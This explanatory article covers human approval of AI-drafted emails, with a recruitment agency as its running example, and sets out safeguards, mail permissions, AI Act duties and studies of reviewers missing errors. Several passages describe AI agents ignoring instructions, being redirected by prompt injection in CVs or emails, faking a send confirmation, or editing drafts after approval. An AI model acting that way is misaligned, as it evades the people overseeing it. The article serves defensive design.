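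These are mostly experiments with broad goals, so they are weak evidence of how often a company's narrower system would misbehave, but they do show where human review could help. Someone who approved only the instruction to be kind would probably have seen nothing wrong with it. The first thank-you email to a stranger would have revealed the problem, and a limit of ten emails a day would have kept it small. The number of emails an agent can send is therefore a reason to have a person approve the first few after each change to an instruction or template, and to cap how many the agent can send.

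Reviewers who approve each message separately can miss a repeated fault. If four recruiters share the queue, each might see only one rejected applicant with a particular foreign degree and find nothing odd. The agency would still need someone to look for patterns across many outputs, as Baum and Laux suggest.

Some unwanted email has no visible fault. The Data Protection Commission received 245 complaints about electronic marketing in 2025, and 73% concerned unsolicited email. The usual problems were missing consent and opt-outs that senders ignored or that didn't work. A reviewer can't tell from a well-written offer that the customer unsubscribed last month, but software can check the opt-out list before sending it.

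Approval also does not protect recipients if the sender wants to deceive them. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* describes a press enquiry to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, from a reporter who turned out to be machine-generated. If the site's operators intended the deception, a human reviewer working for them would presumably have approved the email.

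### What approval can cost

Waiting for a person's approval can harm the recipient. Suppose approval delays each of the agency's 200 emails by a day. The 199 other applicants then wait a day so that the recruiter has a chance to catch one mistake. The delay does little harm to a rejected applicant, but it can do serious harm to a bank customer who needs to know that someone is emptying her account, or to a patient whose appointment has moved to this afternoon. For messages like these, the organisation should compare the harm of a wrong email with the harm of a late one. A customer may lose her savings if a fraud warning arrives late, while a false warning only means she has to make a phone call.

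People may also make more mistakes than the system on routine messages. A recruiter can mistype an interview time that software would copy correctly from the calendar. Even the tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* awarded Moffatt twenty dollars too little in damages, because it put the total cost of the two tickets ten dollars too low and the total at the reduced fare ten dollars too high. Approval reduces errors overall only if the reviewer catches more than she adds. An organisation can measure this by having her review a batch of routine drafts and comparing her versions with the originals. If she mainly changes the greeting, her time would be better spent on other work.

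Another objection is that approval can hide who is responsible. Air Canada tried to distance itself from its chatbot. When a company has an approval step, both the company and its software supplier can blame the employee who clicked "approve". But the recruiter may not have chosen the system, written its instructions or decided how many drafts she had to get through that afternoon. The tribunal's reasoning in the Air Canada case suggests that the company would remain liable to the customer, but this doesn't protect the recruiter from blame at work. The agency can reduce the problem by naming a manager who answers for the system's instructions, data and workload, and recording that manager's name separately from the approver's.

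Fixed templates and restricted recipients avoid much of the delay and don't depend on anyone's attention. An agent that reuses a template a lawyer has checked can't invent a policy, and one that can write only to the address on file can't send a CV to a journalist. But templates work better for delivery updates than for replies to grieving customers with unusual questions, and staff have to keep them current. Neither safeguard checks the decision behind the message, so the agency's mistaken rejection could have passed both.

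## How does an approval step before sending work?

An approval step separates the software that writes an email from the software that can send it. The AI system submits a draft, which waits until a person approves, edits or rejects it. A release service then sends the approved version. If nobody decides, the email is not sent.

### One rejection, from draft to log

The recruitment agency's mistaken rejection starts several steps before the system writes the email. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages of AI screening. Software parses each CV, extracting structured facts, and turns those facts into lists of numbers. It scores applicants, either by how closely their numbers match those for the job description or by using a score from a language model, and then ranks them. At the agency, the parser records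 a foreign master's degree as a school certificate, so the applicant's score drops and the system writes a polite rejection.

The system submits this draft to the approval software, which stores a copy that the system can't change. The software then classifies the message by subject and recipient. Because the message is a rejection addressed to someone outside the agency, the software adds it to the queue of the recruiter responsible for the vacancy.

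The recruiter opens the draft next to the application and the facts the parser extracted. She notices the CV lists a master's degree and the extracted record doesn't. She rejects the draft, corrects the record and has the system rank the applicants again. This time the applicant comes third, and the system drafts an invitation, which needs its own approval.

The correction also moves another applicant from eighth to ninth. If that person's invitation has already gone out, the agency has to interview nine people or disappoint someone. It can avoid this by holding all eight invitations until the recruiter has finished with the rejections.

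The simplified code below shows the whole process. The "fingerprint" is a short value that software calculates from the complete message, and it changes if anything in the message changes.

```
submit(draft)                      # the only step open to the AI system
    m.copy  = frozen recipients, subject, text, attachments
    m.code  = fingerprint(m.copy)
    m.state = HELD
    m.route = ROUTINE or PERSON    # in doubt: PERSON
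    if m.route == ROUTINE: approve(m, m.code)

approve(m, code_on_screen)         # a signed-in reviewer or a listed rule
    require m.state == HELD and code_on_screen == m.code
    m.approved_code = m.code
    m.state = APPROVED

edit(m, new_copy)                  # a signed-in reviewer
    require m.state == HELD or m.state == APPROVED
    m.copy = new_copy
    m.code = fingerprint(new_copy)
    m.approved_code = none
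    m.state = HELD

reject(m)                          # a signed-in reviewer
    require m.state == HELD
    m.state = REJECTED

deadline(m)
    if m.state == HELD: m.state = EXPIRED, alert a stand-in

release(m)                         # only the release service
    require m.state == APPROVED
    require fingerprint(m.copy) == m.approved_code
    m.state = SENDING
    if send(m.copy) returns "accepted": m.state = SENT
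    else: m.state = UNCLEAR        # a person investigates

# every step also adds an entry to the log
```

The UNCLEAR state covers cases such as a lost connection, when the release service may not have confirmation that the mail server accepted the email. Trying again could send the applicant two rejections. OpenWork Labs, which makes a toolkit for AI agents, takes the same precaution in *Send an existing Outlook draft after explicit user confirmation*, where the sample error lists the outcome as "unknown" and marks the request as not retryable. A successful request returns "accepted", which doesn't prove that the email reached anyone.

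### Who has permission to send

An approval step is reliable only if the mail service refuses the AI agent's request to send. Telling the agent to ask first is not enough, because it may ignore the instruction, or a stranger's email may override it through prompt injection. The mail service can refuse because every program that connects to a mailbox has a set of permissions, which the service checks on every request.

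Microsoft has separate permissions for drafting and sending email. Programs access its mail service through an interface called Microsoft Graph, where the Mail.ReadWrite permission lets them create, read, change and delete mail. According to Microsoft, it "does not include permission to send mail", which requires Mail.Send. The agency can therefore give its AI system Mail.ReadWrite and reserve Mail.Send for the release service.

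Gmail has no permission for drafting alone. The narrowest general permission that covers drafts is gmail.compose, which Google describes as "Manage drafts and send emails". Google's *Method* page on creating a draft lists three permissions, any of which is enough, and Google lists the same three for sending a draft. An agent that can save a draft in Gmail can therefore also send it.

| Task | Microsoft Graph | Gmail |
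|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Mail.Read | gmail.readonly |
| Create and change drafts | Mail.ReadWrite, which excludes sending | gmail.compose, which includes sending |
| Send an existing draft | Mail.Send | gmail.compose, gmail.modify or full access |
| Send a new message without access to drafts | Mail.Send | gmail.send |

An agency that uses Gmail should keep the drafts outside Gmail, such as in the approval software's own database. The AI system then needs at most permission to read mail, and the release service needs only gmail.send. Alternatively, a small program could hold the gmail.compose permission and offer the AI system a single command, "save draft". This also works, but the agency then depends on its own program to block sending, because gmail.compose allows it.

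If the release service runs without a signed-in user, the Mail.Send permission lets it send email as anyone in the organisation unless an administrator restricts it to particular mailboxes. The agency should therefore limit the service to the recruitment mailbox. The service should also contain no language model, so that text in a CV cannot influence what it does.

Employees can accidentally undermine this arrangement. Microsoft does not require an administrator's consent when a user lets an app send mail as her, so a recruiter who connects a new AI assistant to her mailbox may let it send email without approval, unless the agency blocks such connections. Calendar invitations can also carry text to outsiders, so an agent that can create them can still write to applicants.

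### Tying approval to one exact message

Approval should apply to the exact message the reviewer saw. A one-letter edit can change "We are not able to invite you" to "We are now able to invite you", and software can't reliably tell a harmless correction from a change of meaning. Any edit, even a corrected comma, should therefore cancel the approval.

Microsoft's mail service illustrates the risk. Microsoft explains that a request to send an existing draft identifies the draft but doesn't include its content. The service therefore sends whatever the draft contains at that moment. If the AI system still has the Mail.ReadWrite permission, it could change the text or the recipient after the recruiter has approved the draft.

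The draft's identifier is not a reliable way to check whether the text has changed. It stays the same when the text is edited, and Microsoft notes that by default it changes when someone moves the draft to another folder. Microsoft also gives each draft a version marker, the changeKey, which appears in its published sample responses. The release service could compare markers before sending, but the AI system might still change the draft after the comparison and before the email is sent. It is safer for the release service to keep its own frozen copy and put that copy in the send request, which Microsoft also supports.

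The frozen copy has to include everything the applicant will receive:

- All recipients count, including those in the Cc and Bcc fields. If an address stands for a mailing list, the reviewer needs to see who is on it, because its membership may change after approval.
- Attachments count by their content. A file called "feedback.pdf" can keep its name while someone replaces what is in it.
- The software must fill in placeholders such as the applicant's name before the review, or the recruiter approves a template instead of an email.
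- A link to an online document leaves a gap, because the document can change later. The agency can attach a fixed version or forbid such links.

Approval can also become outdated even if the text of the email stays the same. Suppose the recruiter approves a rejection at noon, and at one o'clock the applicant sends proof that a German authority has recognised her degree. The email is now wrong. The approval should therefore also refer to a specific version of the applicant's file, and the email should return to the queue when a new document arrives.

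Silence must not count as approval, because it doesn't show what the reviewer thinks. She may be ill, the notification may have failed, or she may have left the draft open because something bothered her. If the email goes out when the time is up, the agency has interruptible sending rather than an approval step. When a draft expires, the system should leave it unsent and alert a stand-in, so that applicants don't wait for weeks. Messages too urgent to wait, such as a bank's fraud warnings, are better openly exempted from approval and written from a fixed template.

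### What the reviewer needs to see

A polite, well-written rejection email reads the same whether or not the applicant deserved it, so the recruiter needs to see four other things to judge whether the decision was fair.

She needs the applicant's original CV and letter, because a summary from the same system would repeat the mistake about the degree.

She needs to see the source facts (the details the system extracted and used) next to the passages they came from. If the system misread a master's degree as a "school certificate", the screen should show that entry beside the line in the CV that names the degree. Punzi and colleagues describe parsing as difficult because CVs vary so much in layout and wording, so this comparison is a sensible place to look for errors.

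She needs the ranking and the reasons for it, ideally as a counterfactual explanation of the kind AESIA recommends. A system that compares lists of numbers may not produce such an explanation by itself, so the software firm has to build a way to get one.

She also needs to know what is uncertain. A factual warning, such as "this qualification is not in our reference list", is more useful than a confidence score, because a system can be confident and wrong. The parser may have given the school certificate a high score. The screen could also show how many other applicants have a degree from the same university and how many of them the system rejected, which would reveal a repeated fault that she couldn't see from a single file.

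Some of this information may not exist, because the software firm may know too little about the general-purpose model it builds on. Gardhouse and colleagues raise this problem for agents, and Punzi and colleagues also find it in recruitment systems. A good screen does not fix the problem, but it can show the recruiter that the agency has never tested the system on degrees from a particular country.

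The screen could also show the application first, and the ranking only after the recruiter has written down her own assessment. This takes longer, so the agency might do it only for applicants who narrowly missed an invitation and those with a warning on their file.

### Changing the wording or the decision

The approval step can help the agency meet its duties under Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, but each part of the step covers only some of those duties.

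| Part of the process | Duty it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the email | Being able to stop the system in a safe state (Article 14) | The agency may still use the ranking elsewhere, for instance in a shortlist for the client |
| Showing the file, the facts and the reasons | Understanding the system and interpreting its output (Article 14) | The screen can't show limits that the software firm doesn't know about |
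| Factual warnings | Awareness of automation bias (Article 14) | A recruiter can get used to warnings and ignore them |
| Rejecting the draft and reopening the decision | Being able to disregard, override or reverse the output (Article 14) | It comes too late for emails that have already gone out |
| Sending drafts to named, trained reviewers | Competent overseers with authority and support (Article 26) | Naming a reviewer doesn't give her enough time |
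| Logging | Monitoring the system and keeping its logs (Article 26) | Someone has to read the log and act on it |

The agency has to tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved. No part of the process does this, so the agency must do it separately, though it could add the information to the email template.

The legal value of the recruiter's approval depends largely on what the "edit" button can change. If she can correct only the wording, her approval would support almost none of the duties in Article 14, and it would not count as human involvement in the decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. This would be true even if she made all 192 rejections kinder and clearer and the log recorded hours of careful work.

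The software can prevent this confusion by asking the recruiter separately whether the decision about the applicant is right and whether the email reports it properly. If she answers "no" to the first question, the software would stop the email and reopen the application without requiring a manager's permission. She could still answer both questions on one screen. If a colleague has already reviewed the decision properly, she needs to answer only the question about the email, and the log should name the colleague.

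### Which messages go to a person

The software also has to decide which drafts a person must review, a step called routing. The agency can often route drafts without analysing their text. One part of the system writes only rejections, so everything it produces goes to a recruiter. Invitations also go to a recruiter, because they depend on the same ranking as the rejections.

Other messages that a person should always review include replies to applicants who dispute a decision, answers to requests for an explanation, job offers and their withdrawal, and any email with an attachment from someone's file. Only messages on a short list should skip review. At the agency, these could be acknowledgements and interview reminders that ordinary software fills in from a fixed template. The language model doesn't write the text or choose the recipient, so a hidden instruction in a CV can't change either.

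Listing the kinds of email an AI system may send without approval is safer than listing the subjects it may not. A rule that holds every email containing the word "unsuccessful" would miss a rejection that says "we have decided to continue with other candidates". With a list of permitted emails, anything new or unusual goes to a person by default.

Free-form replies are harder to route because the agency can't tell from their origin what they are about. It may use a classifier, a program that estimates each message's subject. Suppose the system answers 1,000 applicants' emails a month and 50 of them concern a disputed decision. A classifier that recognises 90% of those lets 5 sensitive replies go out without review. If it also mistakes 10% of the 950 routine messages for sensitive ones, the recruiter gets 95 drafts she didn't need to see. The agency can make the classifier more cautious so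 that it misses fewer sensitive messages, but she will then have more routine drafts to read. A needless review usually takes a minute, whereas an applicant may lose a job because of a missed one, so it makes sense to accept many needless reviews.

Uncertain cases should go to a named person who can assign them, such as a senior recruiter. A shared mailbox is a poor choice because everyone may assume someone else is checking it. The same person should get the draft if the classifier fails to respond. The classifier should be separate from the system that wrote the draft. It should rely on the template, recipient and attachments where it can, because an applicant's email might contain an instruction to treat the reply as routine.

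Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, would rely more on anticipatory oversight. They describe a "Secretary Agent" that answers a research-group leader's routine mail, declines low-priority requests and passes on whatever needs her attention. It handles dozens of items an hour, so approving each one would defeat the purpose of having it. The limits she sets in advance therefore include conditions under which the agent must hand over to her.

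This suits a professor who gets too many speaking invitations, but it suits the agency less well because "declining requests" there means rejecting job applicants. One proposed condition, an uncertainty threshold, also would not have caught the misread degree if the parser reported high confidence. A rule that sends every unlisted foreign qualification to a specialist would have caught it, provided the software could still recognise the qualification as foreign.

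Routing will sometimes fail, and the fix depends on the cause. Baum and colleagues distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection. At the agency, a manager might have left job withdrawals off the list, or a developer might have coded the list wrongly. The AI system might have sent its message through a route that the rules don't cover, or nobody might have checked the log. Whatever the cause, someone should write to the affected applicant personally, search the log for similar messages and change the rule. Reviewers also need a button marked "this should have gone to someone else", because they are often the first to notice.

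### Approval in current products

A small organisation can set up an approval step without writing any software. Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service for organisations, can hold outgoing messages until a moderator approves them. Microsoft's *Use mail flow rules for message approval scenarios in Exchange Online* gives the example of a trainee whose messages to outsiders go to a manager first. The agency could give its AI system its own mailbox and apply the same rule. It could also require two approvals in a row, say from a recruiter and then a compliance officer.

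The service keeps the original message in a special mailbox until the moderator decides, according to Microsoft's *Moderated recipients in Exchange Online*. This should stop the AI system from changing the message in the meantime. An unanswered request expires after two days and the message doesn't go out. But the service processes expired messages only every seven days, so the sender may wait up to nine days to hear that the request expired.

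Microsoft's *Mail flow rule actions in Exchange Online* warns that if the rule sends messages to the sender's manager for approval and the directory lists no manager, Exchange delivers them without any approval. An AI system's mailbox may well have no manager on record, so the agency should name a moderator directly. The moderator receives only the email, without the application or the ranking, so they could catch a wrong attachment but not the misread degree.

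ChatGPT can send email through a connected Gmail or Outlook account. Before it acts, it may show a card on which the user can decline, allow the action once, or also allow future low-risk actions. According to OpenAI, some cards also offer "Always allow". A broader setting, "Allow all actions", can remove the confirmation altogether. OpenAI says this setting carries elevated risk and leaves it out of the standard settings for whole accounts and workspaces. An agency that used it to send rejections would probably breach OpenAI's rule on human review of high-stakes actions.

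OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT* tells administrators to review each app's actions and enable only those their organisation permits. They can also decide whether new actions become available automatically, and enabling only new read actions seems prudent. These choices matter more now that ChatGPT can start a task by itself when a Gmail message arrives, as OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* describes. If such a task could read private data and send email without asking, it would have all three properties that Meta warns about in its rule.

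The content of the approval card matters as much as whether the card appears. In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, the reviewer clicked "Details" to read the exact email before clicking "Allow". Someone in a hurry could presumably click "Allow" without opening the details. ChatGPT failed to include an attachment. When the same reviewer asked Google's Gemini to send an email, it replied that it could not send messages directly but could help draft them.

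Developers who build their own agents often use a toolkit, and LangChain makes one of the best known. It offers a component that checks each action the model proposes against a policy. If the action needs review, the component pauses the agent and saves its progress until a person decides. The person can approve the action, edit it, reject it with feedback or, for some tools, answer the agent directly. LangChain's example of approval is an email draft sent exactly as written.

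According to LangChain, actions that the policy does not list for approval run immediately, so a developer who adds a second way of sending email has to remember to list it. The sample code in LangChain's *humanInTheLoopMiddleware* also builds an approval request that shows only an email's recipient and subject. If a developer copied it unchanged, recruiters would be approving emails they had not read. The developer could easily fix this with another function in the same sample, which displays every detail of an action.

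The component also runs inside the agent's own program, which usually has permission to send, so a programming error could let an email through. OpenWork Labs' toolkit has a similar weakness if the AI system makes the request itself. The request must contain the line "confirmSend: true", but a model can write that line without anyone's approval. Such safeguards help prevent accidents, but a separate release service gives stronger protection because the AI system can't send even if the check fails.

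### A log that shows whether anyone read the email

A log entry such as "approved by M. Weber, 14:02" proves only that somebody clicked a button. An auditor needs more evidence to tell whether that person actually reviewed the message.

| Field | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|
| Fingerprints of the versions shown, approved and sent | Whether the applicant received what the reviewer approved |
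| Original draft and final text | Whether the reviewer changed anything, and whether it mattered |
| Extracted facts, score, rank and warnings on the screen, with the system's version | What the reviewer could have noticed |
| Reviewer's name, role and power to change the decision | Whether the right person decided |
| Times at which the draft was opened and decided | Whether there was time to read it |
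| Documents the reviewer opened | Whether she looked beyond the email |
| Decision about the applicant, separate from approval of the email, with a short reason | Whether she judged the case or only the wording |
| Length of the queue and number of decisions in the past hour | Whether her workload allowed a real review |
| Routing rule and classifier result | Why the draft went to her, or to nobody |
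| Result of sending, later corrections and complaints | Which errors got through |

Suppose one entry shows that the recruiter opened a draft, looked at nothing else and approved it three seconds later. Another shows that she spent two minutes on a draft, opened the CV and wrote "no driving licence, required for this job". The second looks like a real review, and the first may also be one if she had read the application the day before. A single entry therefore proves little, but a thousand three-second approvals with no CV opened would be hard to explain as real reviews.

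Reviewers can also learn to meet the log's requirements without reviewing the drafts properly. If the agency requires two minutes per draft, some will open the CV and look at their phones. If reviewers must give a reason, they may paste the same sentence 192 times, though an auditor can easily find that. The most informative field is probably the decision about the applicant, because an auditor can check it against the file.

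The agency should not assume its supplier's logs contain any of this. The AI Act requires deployers to keep automatic logs, but these may show how the system ranked an applicant without showing what the recruiter did. The draft European standard on logging, prEN 18229-1 (2026), has a clause on events that help deployers monitor a system, but its table of contents mentions the people involved in review only under remote biometric identification.

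The log should be kept outside the mailbox, where neither the AI system nor the reviewers can alter it. Microsoft requires an app to have elevated permissions, with an administrator's consent, before it can modify certain parts of messages that are no longer drafts. This partly protects the sent copy, but an AI system with the Mail.ReadWrite permission can still delete mail.

These records also describe employees in detail, down to the seconds they spent on each task. The agency needs a lawful reason to keep the records, a time limit, and a rule about who may see them. It should be especially careful about using AI to analyse them, since a system meant to monitor and evaluate recruiters' performance would itself be high-risk under Annex III.

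## How often do reviewers catch the errors in AI drafts?

Reviewers often miss most of the errors in AI output, even when they are experts. In the experiment closest to email review, doctors corrected only about a third of the faulty AI-drafted replies to patients. In related tasks, the detection rate (the share of faulty items that reviewers notice and stop or correct) ranges from about one in seven to about three in four. Nobody seems to have measured it for rejections of job applicants, so the recruitment agency has to estimate it from these related tasks.

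### Doctors and replies to patients

Many American patients write to their doctors through an online portal, and some health systems use AI to draft the replies. Under this form of pre-send approval, the doctor edits or discards the draft, and nothing goes out until she presses "send".

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 article in *npj Digital Medicine*, in which Biro and colleagues simulated the review of AI-drafted replies to patients. Twenty primary-care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area each handled 18 patient messages with AI draft replies. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. The researchers checked whether the doctors corrected these problems before "sending" the replies.

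On average, the 20 doctors missed two thirds of the four faulty drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each one, and only one doctor corrected all four. In the accompanying survey, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

The doctors sometimes edited a faulty draft but left the error in. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts entirely unedited. Since they missed the errors in about 67% of these drafts, roughly a quarter of the faulty drafts must have been edited and sent with the error still in them. An entry in the agency's log showing that the recruiter edited a rejection is therefore weak evidence that she checked its facts.

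The experiment had only twenty doctors and four errors, too few to give a precise rate. The patients weren't real, so the doctors may have read less carefully than they would at work. But more than a fifth of the drafts contained errors, and errors that common are probably easier to catch than rare ones. No group wrote its replies from scratch, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the omissions the doctors would have made without the drafts.

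People miss errors in human work too. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) mentions an experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw inserted into a paper. The reviewers were volunteers whose job was to find flaws, though they were not checking AI drafts.

Data from hospitals that use such drafts look more reassuring at first. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals at a large health system in New York City used 19.4% of the drafts they got between October 2023 and August 2024.

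Doctors didn't necessarily find fault with the drafts they left unused, though, because the New York system drafted an answer to every message, including the 80% that received no response. The figures also don't show how many errors remained in the drafts that were sent. In the study by Biro and colleagues, some replies were still wrong after doctors had edited them.

To estimate how many wrong replies reach patients, a health system needs to know how often AI drafts are wrong and how often doctors catch the errors. Researchers have begun to study how often the drafts are wrong. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a tool that compares AI replies with real ones to measure the quality of the drafts, regardless of who reviews them. The team used it in an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary-care doctors.

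### Hiring and lending decisions

A wrong decision matters more to the agency than a wrong sentence. The largest experiment on reviewing such decisions comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany.

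The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as the applicants. These participants did timed addition, as a stand-in for work, and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals then made twelve choices, each between two of these applicants, and earned more if the person they chose had performed well. One group of professionals chose without AI. A second saw recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw recommendations from a "generic" system that used both and strongly favoured men.

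The third group could have noticed the bias. The researchers told its members that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed a grade for each characteristic, so a woman might have two minus signs next to "Female". Yet the professionals followed the generic system as readily as the fair one. They slightly favoured women without AI, showed no such preference with the fair system, and discriminated against women with the generic system.

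The professionals did not follow either system blindly. Even when the two applicants' overall grades were far apart, they picked the one the AI preferred only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore found algorithm aversion (a reluctance to rely on a machine's advice) but no automation bias. Such aversion is the overcorrection that Laux and Ruschemeier warn about.

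These reviewers overrode the AI frequently, but its bias still affected their choices. They also overrode the fair system, partly to suit their own preferences. Frequent overrides are therefore not reliable evidence of good oversight. In interviews afterwards, participants asked for guidance on when to override and said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. Its experiment supports this for quick choices between two short profiles, but is weaker evidence about a recruiter who reads the whole application and telephones the applicant. *Check the box!*, on AI tools that preselect job candidates, reports that the quality of people's decisions depended on how thoroughly they checked the information.

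### Doctors given right and wrong advice

Medical trials can measure errors more exactly because each case has a known answer. In a study published in 2023, Wang and colleagues asked 40 clinicians to look for a torn knee ligament in scans of 200 knees, each working both with and without AI. Their average accuracy rose from 87.2% without AI to 96.4% with it.

The same study is better known for finding that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors that clinicians made with AI. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites this figure as evidence that the AI Act's oversight duty can fail. The clinicians still made fewer errors overall with AI. In 1,000 diagnoses, they would make about 128 errors without AI and 36 with it, and following bad AI advice would explain about 16 of the 36.

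Later trials used language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes one held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

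Doctors who received error-free AI recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose recommendations contained errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of the doctors did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The trial's summary attributes the gap to automation bias, which is probably too simple, because both groups had AI advice and one group's advice was better. The gap may come partly from good advice raising that group's scores and partly from bad advice misleading the other group. The trial would have needed a third group, working without AI, to separate the two effects.

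*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI support made them far more likely to reach an accurate decision, but incorrect support made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 2026 trial with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. All 72 doctors, who had AI training, worked through six cases, three of them with wrong recommendations. Half the doctors also saw warnings about how reliable the AI was, in general and in each case, and scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The plausible range is 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be slight or substantial. Like the Pakistani trial, this one measured the quality of diagnoses, which is related to the detection rate but different from it.

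### How automation bias works

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, according to a standard definition quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*. In an omission error, people overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. The recruiter would make this error if she failed to compare the degree with the CV because no warning appeared. In a commission error, people follow a wrong recommendation, such as approving the mistaken rejection because the system ranked the applicant 140th.

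*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that clearly shows commission errors. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
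|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a manager who looked only at those cases would see little reason to pay for experience. Experience helped when the suggestions were wrong, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of those cases right. The suggestions did not come from a real AI product, so the percentages can't be applied to any particular tool.

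Omission errors are harder to observe, but eye-tracking provides some evidence of them. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a team led by Yan Chen gave radiologists AI suggestions that wrongly indicated no cancer. The share of cancers that a typical radiologist found fell by 32 percentage points. The radiologists' fixation rates also fell, which suggests that they searched the images less closely when the AI indicated no cancer.

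Radiologists can check an AI's output against the image in front of them, but other reviewers may not have the evidence so close at hand. Automation bias grows as an output gets harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A recruiter who would have to look up a foreign university's grading system to check an AI's ranking of a candidate has more reason to accept it than one who only has to check a date. Well-written text may add to the problem by making claims seem more certain than the facts justify. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

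In an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each did six small tasks with an AI coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning that it violated a requirement but passed the automatic checks. The programmers found and fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%), even though the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions.

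In 34 of the 43 failures, the programmers who missed a defect rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings were almost as high when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one. So if the agency asked its recruiter to tick "I am confident that this rejection is correct", it would probably learn very little about whether the rejection was correct.

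Time was a better guide to whether the programmers dealt with the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they did and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it, though part of the difference may be the time needed for the repair. They also spent a smaller share of their time typing when they succeeded, perhaps because they were reading. Skill seemed to help, as the seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and the six beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which should worry employers who assume that staff will get better at checking AI just by using it.

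The results also varied widely with the defect. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in one task and 8% in another. Any single detection rate, including the one-third for doctors in the study by Biro and colleagues, is therefore an average for a particular set of errors, and an organisation whose AI system makes different mistakes should expect a different rate.

Showing reviewers more information does not always help them catch errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people missed small but important errors when they had a long record of an agent's steps to read. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

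### Why rare errors are easier to miss

In most of these experiments, between a fifth and a half of the items were faulty, but the agency's recruiter has one mistaken rejection among 200 emails. Research on other kinds of checking suggests that this lower error rate alone will make her more likely to miss the mistake than the people in the experiments were.

The idea comes from studies of visual search. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in *Nature* in 2005 that volunteers who searched cluttered pictures for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, though the tools were equally well hidden. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and become more willing to answer "nothing there".

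Professionals, too, can miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added mammograms with known cancers to the normal workload of a hospital, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of them. Radiologists missed 12% of the same cases in a test where half the images showed cancer.

When errors are rarer, more of the recruiter's doubts prove unfounded, so laziness alone doesn't explain why she becomes readier to say "nothing there." Suppose something bothers her in 90% of faulty drafts and 5% of sound ones. If a quarter of her 200 drafts are faulty, she will doubt about 45 faulty drafts and 7 or 8 sound ones, so her doubts are right 86% of the time. If only one draft in 200 is faulty, she will probably doubt that one and about 10 sound ones, so her doubts are right about 8% of the time. After a few weeks of following up doubts that come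 to nothing, she may well stop, so the remaining errors become harder for her to catch as the AI system improves.

People also tend to miss more after watching for a long time. In experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a clock face for two hours and reported the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far as usual. They missed noticeably more of these jumps after the first half hour. Later researchers called this the vigilance decrement. It is separate from the effect of rarity because it sets in during a session even if errors stay equally frequent. A recruiter with a long queue of mostly good drafts faces both effects.

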